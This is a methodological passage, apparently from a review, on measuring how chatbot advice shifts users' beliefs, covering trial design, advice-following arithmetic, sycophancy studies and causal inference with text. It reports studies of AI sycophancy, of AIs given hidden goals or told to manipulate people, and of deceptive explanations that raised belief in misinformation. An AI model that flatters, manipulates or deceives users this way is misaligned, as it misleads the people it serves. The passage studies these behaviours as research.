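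These are also self-reports, and people sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants. Luettgau and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A control group removes the bias only if its members feel the same pressure, and someone who has just spent 20 minutes on a hobby has less reason to think the researchers want a change. The information cards used by Akbulut and colleagues are a better control in this respect, because they favoured one side, as the AI did. Paying people for correct answers also helps, because a wrong answer given to please the researcher then costs them money.

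Dropout was low in the advice trial, at about 5%. If 5% were missing from each group, the worst case would be that none of the people missing from the advice groups had followed the advice and everyone missing from the hobby group had. The rates would then be 71.8% and 61.5%, still a gap of 10 points. With 10% missing from each group, the same calculation turns an observed 60% against 50% into 54% against 55%, and the effect disappears. Losses of that size occur even in very short studies. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment that took most people about five minutes, 53 of 557 recruits never gave the final answer that the main outcome depended on.

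The researchers also tested whether the advice improved people's well-being, which they scored by combining ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction. Immediately after the conversation, people in the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show how either kind of conversation compares with none.

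People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't. But nobody randomized who followed it, and the same pattern appeared among people who had talked about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow more advice and feel better.

In each group, including the hobby group that served as a control, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Without that control group, a researcher might have blamed the chatbot for every such case among the people who had asked for advice.

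In the trial, a second model screened every chatbot message and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them, which is an unusual safeguard. Without it, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The participants were also members of the general public having a single conversation, so the results are weak evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for months.

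### How long changed beliefs last

To measure how much of an effect lasts, researchers have to question the control group again too, because opinions also change for other reasons. If the chatbot group is 9 points ahead of the control group on the day of the experiment and 3 points ahead a month later, a third of the effect remains.

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. A control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The AI mostly used what philosophers would call rational persuasion, and a professional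 fact-checker who examined 128 of its claims rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

The later conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* reproduced the immediate drop, but their 11.6-point figure is from the end of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the drop lasts. Changes in political opinion seem to fade more. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. This may be because people keep hearing opposing arguments about current political issues, while few ever hear a detailed case for or against a conspiracy theory they believe.

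### Towards the truth or away from it

A change in belief, even a lasting one, is not in itself a harm or a benefit. Suppose the new pension fund does charge lower fees, and all our savers think there is a 50% chance that it does. Chatbot A convinces them to raise their estimate to 58%, and chatbot B to lower it to 42%. On any measure of movement towards the chatbot's position, the two are equally persuasive, at 8 percentage points each.

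We can tell them apart by scoring the savers' beliefs against the facts. One common method is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The savers' score starts at 0.25. Chatbot A lowers it to 0.18, and chatbot B raises it to 0.34.

Some experiments determine by design whether moving towards the AI's answer makes people more accurate. In the fact-checking task by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right, so any movement towards the AI was also a movement towards the truth. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. This measures how readily people accept correct answers, but not how readily they would have accepted wrong ones. In the same study's opinion task, agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, which can't be classed as an improvement or a deterioration because the questions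 had no factually correct answer.

Where there is no correct answer, researchers can sometimes test whether people are being consistent. For example, they can test whether savers make the error of putting more money into a bad investment because they have already spent money on it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 UK and US adults faced scenarios designed to trigger this error and three other well-known biases. One group had no AI, one could click to see AI advice, one saw the advice automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce the biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed. The analysis of an experiment like this has to treat everyone who could click as one group, whether or not they did, because people who choose to click may already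 be more careful than those who don't.

A true belief can still lead to a bad outcome. A saver who learns the correct fee may transfer their pension because of it and lose a valuable guarantee that came with the old one. By scoring beliefs against the truth, we can show that a chatbot misled a saver about fees, but to show that the saver is worse off, we have to look at everything they gained and lost in the transfer.

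### Following right and wrong advice

An average improvement in accuracy can hide a large loss among the people who got bad advice. Suppose that savers choosing between two funds pick the better one 60% of the time on their own, and that a chatbot picks it 80% of the time. The savers follow the chatbot 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise stick with their own choice. The chatbot's errors are independent of theirs. For 1,000 savers, this gives:

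| Chatbot's advice | Savers | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 480 (60%) | 768 (96%) |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 (60%) | 12 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 780 (78%) |

The chatbot changes 288 wrong choices to right ones and 108 right choices to wrong ones, raising overall accuracy from 60% to 78%. When its advice is wrong, accuracy falls from 60% to 6%, because a saver then chooses correctly only by ignoring the chatbot and being right without it.

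More generally, let u be the users' accuracy alone and s the system's accuracy. Let r be the rate at which users follow right advice and w the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The change in accuracy is then:

s × r × (1 − u) − (1 − s) × w × u

The first product is the gain from right advice and the second is the loss from wrong advice. If people follow both kinds equally often, so that r = w, the expression simplifies to r(s − u). Following advice indiscriminately then raises accuracy if the system is more accurate than its users and lowers it if the system is less accurate. If the savers were more discerning and followed wrong advice only half the time, overall accuracy would reach 82.8%, and accuracy under wrong advice would be 30% instead of 6%.

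The independence assumption matters mostly for the second row of the table. If the same questions confuse both people and chatbots, savers might be right only 30% of the time on the questions the chatbot gets wrong. Bad advice would then lower their accuracy from 30% to 3%, a smaller loss than under independence, and the overall figure would still be 78%.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. Neutral explanations made them follow the AI more often overall, but their accuracy didn't change detectably,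 and in an exploratory analysis much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In terms of the formula, w rose along with r. A company that measured only how often users accepted its advice would have counted the neutral explanations as an improvement.

The quality of an explanation can also make people more selective about which advice they adopt. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when it was badly justified. This is consistent with the previous result, because a fluent model can write a good justification for a wrong prediction.

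### Trials of medical advice

Medicine has many cases with known answers. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. LLMs were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges overlap, so the sign of s − u depends on the model and the users. If users followed advice 90% of the time regardless of quality, the best LLM would raise the accuracy of the weakest group of laypeople by about 26 percentage points, and the worst LLM would lower that of the strongest group by about 4.

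Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested what people decide for themselves after seeing the advice. Their 600 participants in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms written by patients, and chose between emergency care, an appointment with a doctor and treating the symptoms at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again, with a small bonus for a correct final answer. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT and from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. No group chose again without advice, but participants were randomly assigned to the two systems, so the comparison between them is still informative.

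Those participants saw a finished answer to a complete description, but real users have to write the description themselves. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that included this step. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to talk to one of three LLMs or to use whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do next. In our formula, s therefore has to be the accuracy of the advice that users obtain and understand, and a model's exam score is a poor substitute for it.

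Both trials count every mistake equally. Telling a patient with a heart attack to rest at home is worse than telling a patient with a cold to see a doctor, so two systems with the same accuracy could do very different amounts of harm. A full measure of harm from advice would have to weight each error by its consequences.

### Flattering answers

Chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, so some of their bad advice errs in a predictable direction. Two prominent sets of experiments on this tendency, known as sycophancy, seem to reach opposite conclusions.

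Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured what models write. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the 11 models they tested told the user that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

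They then randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. In one experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and an AI's response to it. In another, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with the AI about a conflict from their own lives. On scales from 1 to 7, the sycophantic AI made people feel more in the right, by 2.07 points in the hypothetical dispute and 1.03 in the real one. It also made them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34 points in the hypothetical dispute and 0.49 in the real one.

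The outcome here is a stated intention, which may not match whether people went on to apologize. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was in the wrong. The study also had no group without AI, so the gap of 1.03 points could mean that sycophantic AI made people more self-righteous, that the other AI made them less so, or both.

The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann included decisions made without AI. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake, such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger or what earnings to forecast for a company. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to choose straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

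The researchers define polarization as the difference in average choices between people who leaned in opposite directions:

polarization = E[choice | leaning up] − E[choice | leaning down]

If people inclined to be generous give $2.00 and people inclined to be selfish give $0.50, polarization is the difference, $1.50. A chatbot that reinforced everyone's first instinct would increase polarization. The ordinary chatbot instead reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, although 62% of the arguments it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. The 249 researchers surveyed had expected an increase in 82.3% of cases.

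The more sycophantic chatbot reduced polarization by less than the ordinary one, and its users' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had no chat. So the extra flattery pushed people back towards their first instinct, the same direction that Cheng and colleagues found. The two studies differ mostly in their comparison groups. An ordinary chatbot flatters people but also gives them information and counterarguments, so comparing it with no chatbot measures the combined effect. The subject matter may also play a part, since people's self-image is more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an earnings forecast.

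Less polarization isn't always an improvement. Accuracy rose in the tasks with correct answers, but where the right choice depends on a person's preferences, people may become more alike just because they all get advice from the same source.

Both studies randomize the chatbot's manner and measure the effects, but neither classifies sycophancy as manipulation. Whether flattery bypasses someone's reasoning is a separate question about how the chatbot influences them, and users' ratings don't answer it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, while participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

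### Testing the means and testing the result

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation as both process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, which they count as a harm even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the person. They measured process harm by counting manipulative cues, and used comparisons with the information cards as a proxy for outcome harm.

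The measure of outcome harm is incomplete by the researchers' own definition, under which a change of mind is an outcome harm only if it is against the person's interests. None of the tasks had a wrong answer. The funds and food supplements were invented, and each pair offered a trade-off, such as faster relief against more side effects. This design has a good ethical reason, since researchers can't set out to injure their participants. But a participant whom the AI moved from the risky fund to the stable one counts towards the result just as much as one who moved the other way.

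The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 62.3% switched after a conversation with the hidden-goal AI, compared with 35.2% after reading the cards. The odds of switching were 3.05 times as high with the AI, but the share who switched was less than twice as high. When the AI was explicitly instructed to manipulate, 65.1% switched.

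The health results were different. The AI with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences (50.0% against 57.7%). Explicit instructions to manipulate clearly raised the share of people who switched supplements, from 40.7% when the AI had only the goal to 55.1%. This increase may not be due to manipulation, because participants also found the AI with explicit instructions more knowledgeable and more helpful. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it stilted, and the instructions may have changed more than the number of cues. We can't check this because they counted cues only in the policy conversations.

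In those policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on outside information were associated with more. The researchers didn't randomize the individual cues. A model might well use guilt because a user is already resisting, which would make the appeal look counterproductive even if it helped a little.

A stricter test of manipulation includes options that are bad for participants. Wu and colleagues describe such an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which an AI with hidden objectives steered participants towards harmful options. These participants made significantly more bad decisions than those who interacted with a neutral AI. Researchers can tell from the choices alone that people ended up with something worse, at least within the experiment.

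The facts can serve the same purpose when measuring deception. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues also describe, AI explanations that misrepresented whether a claim was true were more persuasive than honest ones and increased belief in misinformation. The Science study on political persuasion found no such advantage for falsehoods, but it did not assign people to clearly true or clearly false versions of the same explanation.

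## Why randomizing texts does not isolate a feature

Randomly assigning savers to read confident or hedged chatbot answers makes the two groups comparable, but the answers may still differ in more than their confidence. Researchers can therefore record every saver's decision accurately and still be wrong about which part of the answer caused it. Fong and Grimmer identify what else must be true for the difference between the groups to count as the effect of a feature.

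### Splitting a text into Z and B

In Fong and Grimmer's setup, the text that person i reads, Xᵢ, determines both the coded feature, Zᵢ = g(Xᵢ), and the rest of the answer, Bᵢ = h(Xᵢ). The analyst chooses the codebook function g but doesn't know h, so Bᵢ consists of unmeasured treatments. In a pension answer, these might include a warning about exit fees, a worked example or a reassuring last line. Readers respond to the text only through Zᵢ and Bᵢ, so Yᵢ(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ(Zᵢ, Bᵢ).

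Written as two sums, the feature effect (the ATE of the feature) looks much like what an experiment gives us, the difference in means between two groups of readers:

ATE = Σ_b E[Yᵢ(1, b)] × Pr(b) − Σ_b E[Yᵢ(0, b)] × Pr(b)

Difference in means = Σ_b E[Yᵢ(1, b)] × Pr(b | Z = 1) − Σ_b E[Yᵢ(0, b)] × Pr(b | Z = 0)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The ATE gives each form b of the rest of the text the same weight on both sides. The difference in means weights each b by how often it occurs among texts with the feature on one side, and among texts without it on the other.

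Fong and Grimmer show that the two are equal under four assumptions. A well-run experiment can satisfy two of them, that people respond only to the text they read and that texts are assigned at random. The third is that Z and some set of properties B together account for people's average responses, and that every form of B occurs both with and without the feature. If a promise of a cash bonus appeared only in confident answers, researchers could not tell how savers would respond to a hedged answer with the same promise. They would have to measure the promise separately or count it as part of what they mean by confidence.

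The fourth assumption is the crucial one, and it can hold in either of two ways:

- Z and B are independent across the texts, so that Pr(b | Z = 1) = Pr(b | Z = 0) = Pr(b), and the weights in the two lines match.
- B does not affect the average outcome, so the weights make no difference.

Researchers need this same condition in observational studies when they worry about an omitted variable. Randomizing the readers doesn't remove the need for it.

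The fourth assumption cannot hold for every property a critic might invent. Fong and Grimmer construct one such property by copying the labels of Z and switching a fifth of them. It correlates with the feature and appears to affect the outcome, although no reader responds to it. They therefore need the third assumption, which limits B to properties that matter to readers. A critic has to name a difference between confident and hedged answers that plausibly affects readers, not just any difference.

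### A worked example

In an invented example, Fong and Grimmer ask whether negative campaign advertisements lower turnout. Some advertisements focus on policy positions, but the analyst has not coded which ones. Each voter sees one advertisement, chosen at random.

| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among those who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
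| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points when the advertisement is not about policy and by 11 points when it is. Half of all the advertisements are about policy, so the ATE is:

0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.11) = −0.08

To get the difference in means, we need the mix within each group. A quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others:

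(0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39) − (⅓ × 0.40 + ⅔ × 0.50) = 0.360 − 0.467 = −0.107

The estimate is −0.107, a third larger in magnitude than the true effect of −0.08, because advertisements about policy raise turnout and most of them are in the comparison group. Adding more voters would make the estimate more precise, but it would still converge to −0.107.

The same numbers could apply to pension advice. Let Z be hedging, and let B be a figure for the saver's yearly gain from lower fees. The figure makes savers more likely to move their money, and the model tends to leave it out when it hedges. Hedging itself then lowers the share who move by 8 points, but comparing hedged and unhedged answers shows a drop of 10.7 points.

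Now suppose another model has the opposite habit and gives the figure in three quarters of its hedged answers but only a third of the others. The effect of hedging on these savers is still 8 points, but the comparison gives 5.3. A researcher who tested both models might conclude that hedging has twice the effect in one as in the other, when the models differ only in how often they give the figure in hedged and unhedged answers.

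For some decisions, though, 10.7 points is the right number. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that a platform that only chooses which existing texts to show people doesn't need to know why some work better, but an author who can rewrite a text does. In the pension example, a company choosing between its model's existing hedged and unhedged answers should use 10.7, and a company planning to remove only the hedges should use 8.

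### Aliasing and single texts

One property of a text aliases another when the two change together, so that their effects can't be told apart. In the example above the aliasing was partial, because some negative advertisements were about policy and some were not. Aliasing is often complete when researchers write only one text for each condition. Fong and Grimmer cite an experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity get people to vote. The text with the appeal also encouraged people to vote and reminded them which month the election was in, while the comparison text encouraged them to recycle. Everyone who read the appeal also read the reminder, so no analysis can separate their effects. The *Science* study of political persuasion had a similar problem, because its information prompt combined a request for facts with a request for an authoritative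 tone.

Even if two texts differ only in the feature, comparing them shows the feature's effect only alongside the content those texts share. In the example, a matched pair of advertisements about policy would have shown an effect of 11 points, and a pair on other subjects would have shown 5 points. Each result would be correct for its own pair, but neither is the average effect of 8 points. Fong and Grimmer call an effect measured this way a local effect. Applying it to other texts requires assuming that the feature works the same way whatever else the text contains.

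*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites Clark's 1973 argument that researchers should treat the materials in an experiment as a sample, just as they treat the participants. Researchers usually want to know how new people would respond to new texts of the same kind.

AI-generated messages vary enough for this to matter. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 language models on ten US political issues, on 25,982 American adults. The average message moved opinions by about 6 points. The standard deviation of the effects was 3.42 points between messages but 0.98 between models of the same size. If a study compared two such models using one message from each, any difference it found would probably reflect the choice of messages more than the models. With 30 messages per model,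 the average in this study, the standard deviation due to the choice of messages falls to about 0.6 points (3.42/√30). Some of the smaller models wrote off-topic messages, which probably widened the spread.

The confidence interval does not reveal bias in the estimate. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) splits the uncertainty in such experiments into parts, one of which comes from the choice of texts. If every participant in a condition reads the same text, that part is zero, and the standard error can be small even if the estimate is badly biased.

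Both problems are common in published research. Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles with text-based treatments that appeared in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, another property may have aliased the feature of interest. 97% used only one text per condition, and 62% had both problems. None of the five conjoint experiments, which randomize several attributes of a profile independently, had an aliased feature, but all of them used a single text per condition. These percentages depend on Fong and Grimmer's own reading of each design, and they measure how many results are open to doubt. Fewer may be wrong.

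### A hundred versions of one argument

Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to use many texts per condition. They tried it in an experiment on the Hong Kong protests, which began in 2019 over a law allowing extradition to mainland China. They tested whether Americans become more willing to help the protesters after learning that the United States made a commitment to Hong Kong in the Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the US should help. The researchers ran it with 1,983 people in December 2019 and another 2,072 in October 2020.

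Each participant read a text containing two or three arguments. The commitment was one of seven possible arguments, which also included the protesters' bravery, China's mistreatment of its own citizens and the threat China poses to US security. The researchers combined the arguments at random, so the commitment appeared alongside different arguments in different texts. They also varied the number of arguments. If every text had contained exactly two, adding the commitment would always have meant dropping another argument, and the experiment could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

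They also wrote 100 versions of the commitment argument. Some named the Act and others mentioned only a bill. Each version gave the date as 1992, 27 years ago, George H. W. Bush's presidency or an unspecified time in the past. The promise was to protect Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy, its right to govern itself or some combination of these. Together with the variants of the other six arguments, this made 555,660 possible texts.

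When texts vary in several features, researchers usually estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the effect of one feature averaged over the combinations of the others.

| Effect of the commitment argument, in points | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All versions together | 5.23 (95% interval 1.8 to 8.6) | 2.68 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| After adjusting for dates | 4.74 (1.2 to 8.3) | 2.54 (0.3 to 4.8) |

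None of the other six arguments had a detectable effect in either run.

The second row controls for dates, which someone could have raised as a confound after the experiment. Many of the texts mentioned dates around 1990, which might have reminded readers of a time of American dominance or made the commitment seem out of date. Texts with such dates were 24 percentage points more likely to contain the commitment in the first run and 22 points more likely in the second. But some versions of the commitment had no date, and some of the other arguments did, so the researchers could code the dates and add them to the regression. The effect of the commitment hardly changed. If they had used only one version of the commitment and it had mentioned 1992, they would have needed a new experiment to separate the two effects.

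In the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so some of the 5.23-point effect could have come from giving more arguments for helping the protesters. This probably mattered little, because the other arguments had almost no effect. The researchers fixed the problem in 2020 by randomizing the number of arguments separately. The effect was then about half as large, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

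Even with 100 versions, researchers can't separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of anything else the versions all share. For example, they all mention American legislation, so readers might have responded to learning that Congress had once taken an interest in Hong Kong.

### Editing one property of a text

Researchers can shuffle arguments because each one occupies its own part of the text, but confidence is harder to shuffle because it can run through every sentence. Tierney and colleagues studied a similar property, intellectual humility, which they define as respecting other people's views, considering counterarguments and admitting the limits of one's own knowledge. Participants wrote 343 statements about gun control, climate change or immigration, roughly half of them humble. Other participants then edited each statement to reverse its humility and keep everything else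 the same, and 1,400 people evaluated the resulting 1,830 texts.

The researchers compared each original text with its edited versions and averaged the differences. Any property the editors did not change cancels out, including those nobody thought to code. On five-point scales, humility made a statement seem 0.57 points less aggressive, but also 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive. The study measured how readers judged the texts, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

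The method works only if the editors change nothing except humility. The researchers had readers rate the humility of each text and removed the 6% of edits that had moved it in the wrong direction. That check can't detect other changes. In one published example, the writer demands that gun control be passed "immediately" in the original but suggests passing it "soon" in the edited version, which changes what the writer is asking for. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because a more moderate demand could be part of what makes the statement humble.

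### Which properties to adjust for

Researchers who study texts have an advantage over those who study, say, people's diets: every property that could confound the comparison is in the text. If a critic names one, they can go back and code it. Fong and Grimmer recommend starting with properties that are common and likely to affect the outcome. A simple formula shows why. If the effects of two properties just add up, then:

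difference in means = feature effect + β × (p₁ − p₀)

Here β is the effect of the other property, p₁ is the share of texts with the feature that also have this property, and p₀ is the share among texts without the feature. Suppose that a warning about exit fees makes savers 10 points less likely to move their money. If the warning appears in 20% of confident answers and 60% of hedged ones, the comparison overstates the effect of confidence by 4 points. If it appears in none of the confident answers and 4% of the hedged ones, the error is 0.4 points.

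Fong and Grimmer also advise against adjusting for properties that are consequences of the feature. Their example is the tone of a negative advertisement. They regard tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative, even though an attack could be written in a cheerful tone. Adjusting for tone would therefore remove part of the effect they want to measure.

This distinction can change a result substantially. Suppose confident answers lead 8% more savers to move their money, but the figure drops to 2% once the researchers adjust for a second property. If that property is the exit-fee warning, 2% is the better estimate, because a developer could make the chatbot more confident and still keep the warning. The better estimate is 8% if the property is how expert the answer sounds, because sounding expert is a large part of sounding confident. The calculation is the same in both cases, and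 researchers can't tell from the data which figure is right, because that depends on what they mean by confidence. They should therefore define it before they see the results.

Length can be both a consequence of changing a feature and a confounder. Removing hedges such as "might" and "possibly" unavoidably shortens an answer by a few words, but dropping two paragraphs about risk is a separate change. A word count combines the two, so it is better to code the missing paragraphs directly.

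Readers may also draw conclusions that are not in the text. A saver might infer from a chatbot's confident tone that it has checked the pension provider's records. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey described this kind of problem in 2018, and Fong and Grimmer treat it as separate from the one they study. Coding more properties of the text won't solve it, because the inference happens in the reader's mind. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to ask the savers what they assumed.

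### Sampling many answers from one model

A language model can write a thousand answers in minutes at almost no cost, so researchers can easily use many texts per condition. A large sample averages out accidents, such as an unusually good analogy in a single answer, but it does not remove consistent differences between the conditions. Suppose researchers collect 500 answers from a model told to be confident and 500 from the same model told to hedge. If the model mentions exit fees in 20% of its confident answers and 60% of its hedged ones, more answers will only bring the observed shares closer to those rates, which is why the number of texts does not appear in the formula above.

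In the Hong Kong experiment, the researchers decided at random which arguments appeared together. When a model writes the whole answer, its training determines which properties tend to occur together, even if the researchers use one neutral prompt and sort the answers into confident and hedged afterwards.

A study of friendly chatbots shows how strong these links can be. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on them. On questions with known answers, the warmer models made 7.43 percentage points more errors on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Their replies were also shorter, at 734 characters instead of 877. Training two of the models on colder replies did not cause a similar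 rise in errors, which suggests that the warmth caused the rise, not the extra training.

No users took part in that study, but its results matter for experiments with users. If half the participants talked to a warm model and half to the original, the two groups would get different amounts of warmth, accuracy, agreement and text. If decisions got worse, any of these differences could be the cause. Prompting for warmth instead of training for it had similar effects on errors in the two models tested, but they were smaller and less consistent. Steering the model by changing its internal activations may not help either, since steering "is rarely 'surgical'", according to *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026).

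Ben-Michael and Branson estimated how much bias such links can cause. They took 21,630 comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab, 42% of which contained profanity, and simulated an experiment on whether profanity makes a comment seem more hateful. They also simulated the 1,000 participants, generating their responses from a statistical model fitted to the comments. When the simulation drew comments as they naturally occur, the bias exceeded 2.5 standard errors. With a bias of that size, a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 30% of the time. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged, so the interval would almost never contain the true effect.

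Ben-Michael and Branson address this by selecting which texts participants see. The researcher generates a large pool, perhaps 10,000 texts with the feature and 10,000 without it, and describes each text numerically. An algorithm then sets each text's probability of entering the experiment so that the two groups are alike, on average, in every measured property except the feature. The groups may still differ in properties that the numbers don't capture. The texts that are easiest to match may also not be typical of what people read, so Ben-Michael and Branson include a setting that trades closer matching against a more representative selection. They suggest starting with close matching and then reading the selected texts to see what is missing.

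Some texts have no match that lacks the feature being studied. The most hostile comments in their data often contained several swear words, and there were no comparable comments without any, so they could not design an experiment to isolate the effect of profanity in such comments. Pension advice could have the same problem. If a model always recommends professional advice when it hedges and never when it is confident, researchers can't separate the effects of hedging and recommending professional advice by choosing among its answers, however many it writes.

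## Finding features and testing them on separate data

So far we have assumed that our researchers know which feature they want to study before they collect data. In practice, they often start with a few hundred pension answers, a record of which savers moved their money, and no firm idea why some answers worked better. They might read the most successful answers, notice that many contain a worked example, and test whether worked examples make savers more likely to move their money. If they run this test on the same answers that gave them the idea, they can't trust the result, even if they assigned the answers to savers at random.

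### Where a codebook function comes from

Egami and colleagues describe three ways to develop a codebook function, g, the rule that turns texts into coded features. Researchers can read some of the texts and write coding rules, label some texts by hand and train a program to label the rest, or let an algorithm group the texts without giving it any categories. All three draw on the data, since even researchers who code by hand usually read some of the texts before settling on their rules.

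No collection of texts has a single correct g. Researchers might sort answers about pensions by tone or by the risks mentioned, depending on their research question. In the 2018 preprint of their paper, Egami and colleagues list four things to look for in a codebook: people can interpret it, it bears on a theory, its labels match the texts, and researchers can apply it with the time and money they have. Theoretical interest often conflicts with accurate labels. "Builds trust" sounds more important than "names the financial regulator", but if the rule only detects the regulator's name, the second label is the accurate one.

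### Categories that depend on chance

Developing g from the same data used to estimate effects causes two problems. Egami and colleagues illustrate the less familiar one with four imaginary people who write about politics, with or without a treatment.

| Person | Subject if treated | Subject if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| 3 | Polarization | Immigration |
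| 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

Suppose researchers randomly choose two of four people to treat, read all four responses, and create a category for each topic they find. There are six possible ways to choose the two people.

| People treated | Subjects in the responses | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Morals, immigration | 2 |
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | Morals, polarization, taxes, immigration | 4 |
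| 3 and 4 | Polarization, taxes | 2 |

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible assignments equals the true effect. For example, two of the four people would write about morals if treated and nobody would otherwise, so the true effect of the treatment on writing about morals is 0.5. If researchers had chosen this category in advance, they would get an estimate of 1 from the first assignment, 0.5 from each of the four in the middle row, and 0 from the last. These six estimates average 0.5, which is the true effect.

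Researchers who take their categories from the responses get no estimate for morals from the last assignment, because nobody wrote about morals. Without that estimate they can't average all six, so the bias is undefined. Leaving out the last assignment doesn't help, because the other five average 0.6.

This violates SUTVA, the assumption that each person's response depends only on that person's own treatment. The four people don't influence each other, but the code for one person's text depends on what the others wrote, and therefore on which treatments the others got. Fixing the list of categories solves only part of the problem. If researchers train a program to sort texts into those categories, it could still sort the same text differently under a different treatment assignment.

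The problem also arises when the text is the treatment. Suppose a few savers who were going to move their money anyway happen to read answers with worked examples, and the researchers notice the examples and create a category for them. If the same savers had read answers with a reassuring last line, the researchers might have created a category for reassurance instead.

### Twenty useless features

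The other problem is overfitting, which means mistaking a chance pattern in one sample for a real effect. Suppose researchers code 20 features of the pension answers, none of which has any effect, and test each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In half of such studies, the largest of the 20 estimates would be more than 2.1 standard errors from zero, and most readers would take that estimate for a real effect.

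Statisticians can correct for multiple tests if they know how many there were, but a researcher who has read 300 answers and noticed the worked examples can't say how many other features they would have noticed if the data had come out differently. Researchers can also keep adjusting a definition, for instance by counting a worked example only if it contains a figure in pounds. Egami and colleagues point out that people easily find a justification for a category after the fact, even if the pattern behind it is random. Rereading the texts to see whether a category makes sense is therefore not enough to stop even honest researchers from fooling themselves.

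### A procedure in five steps

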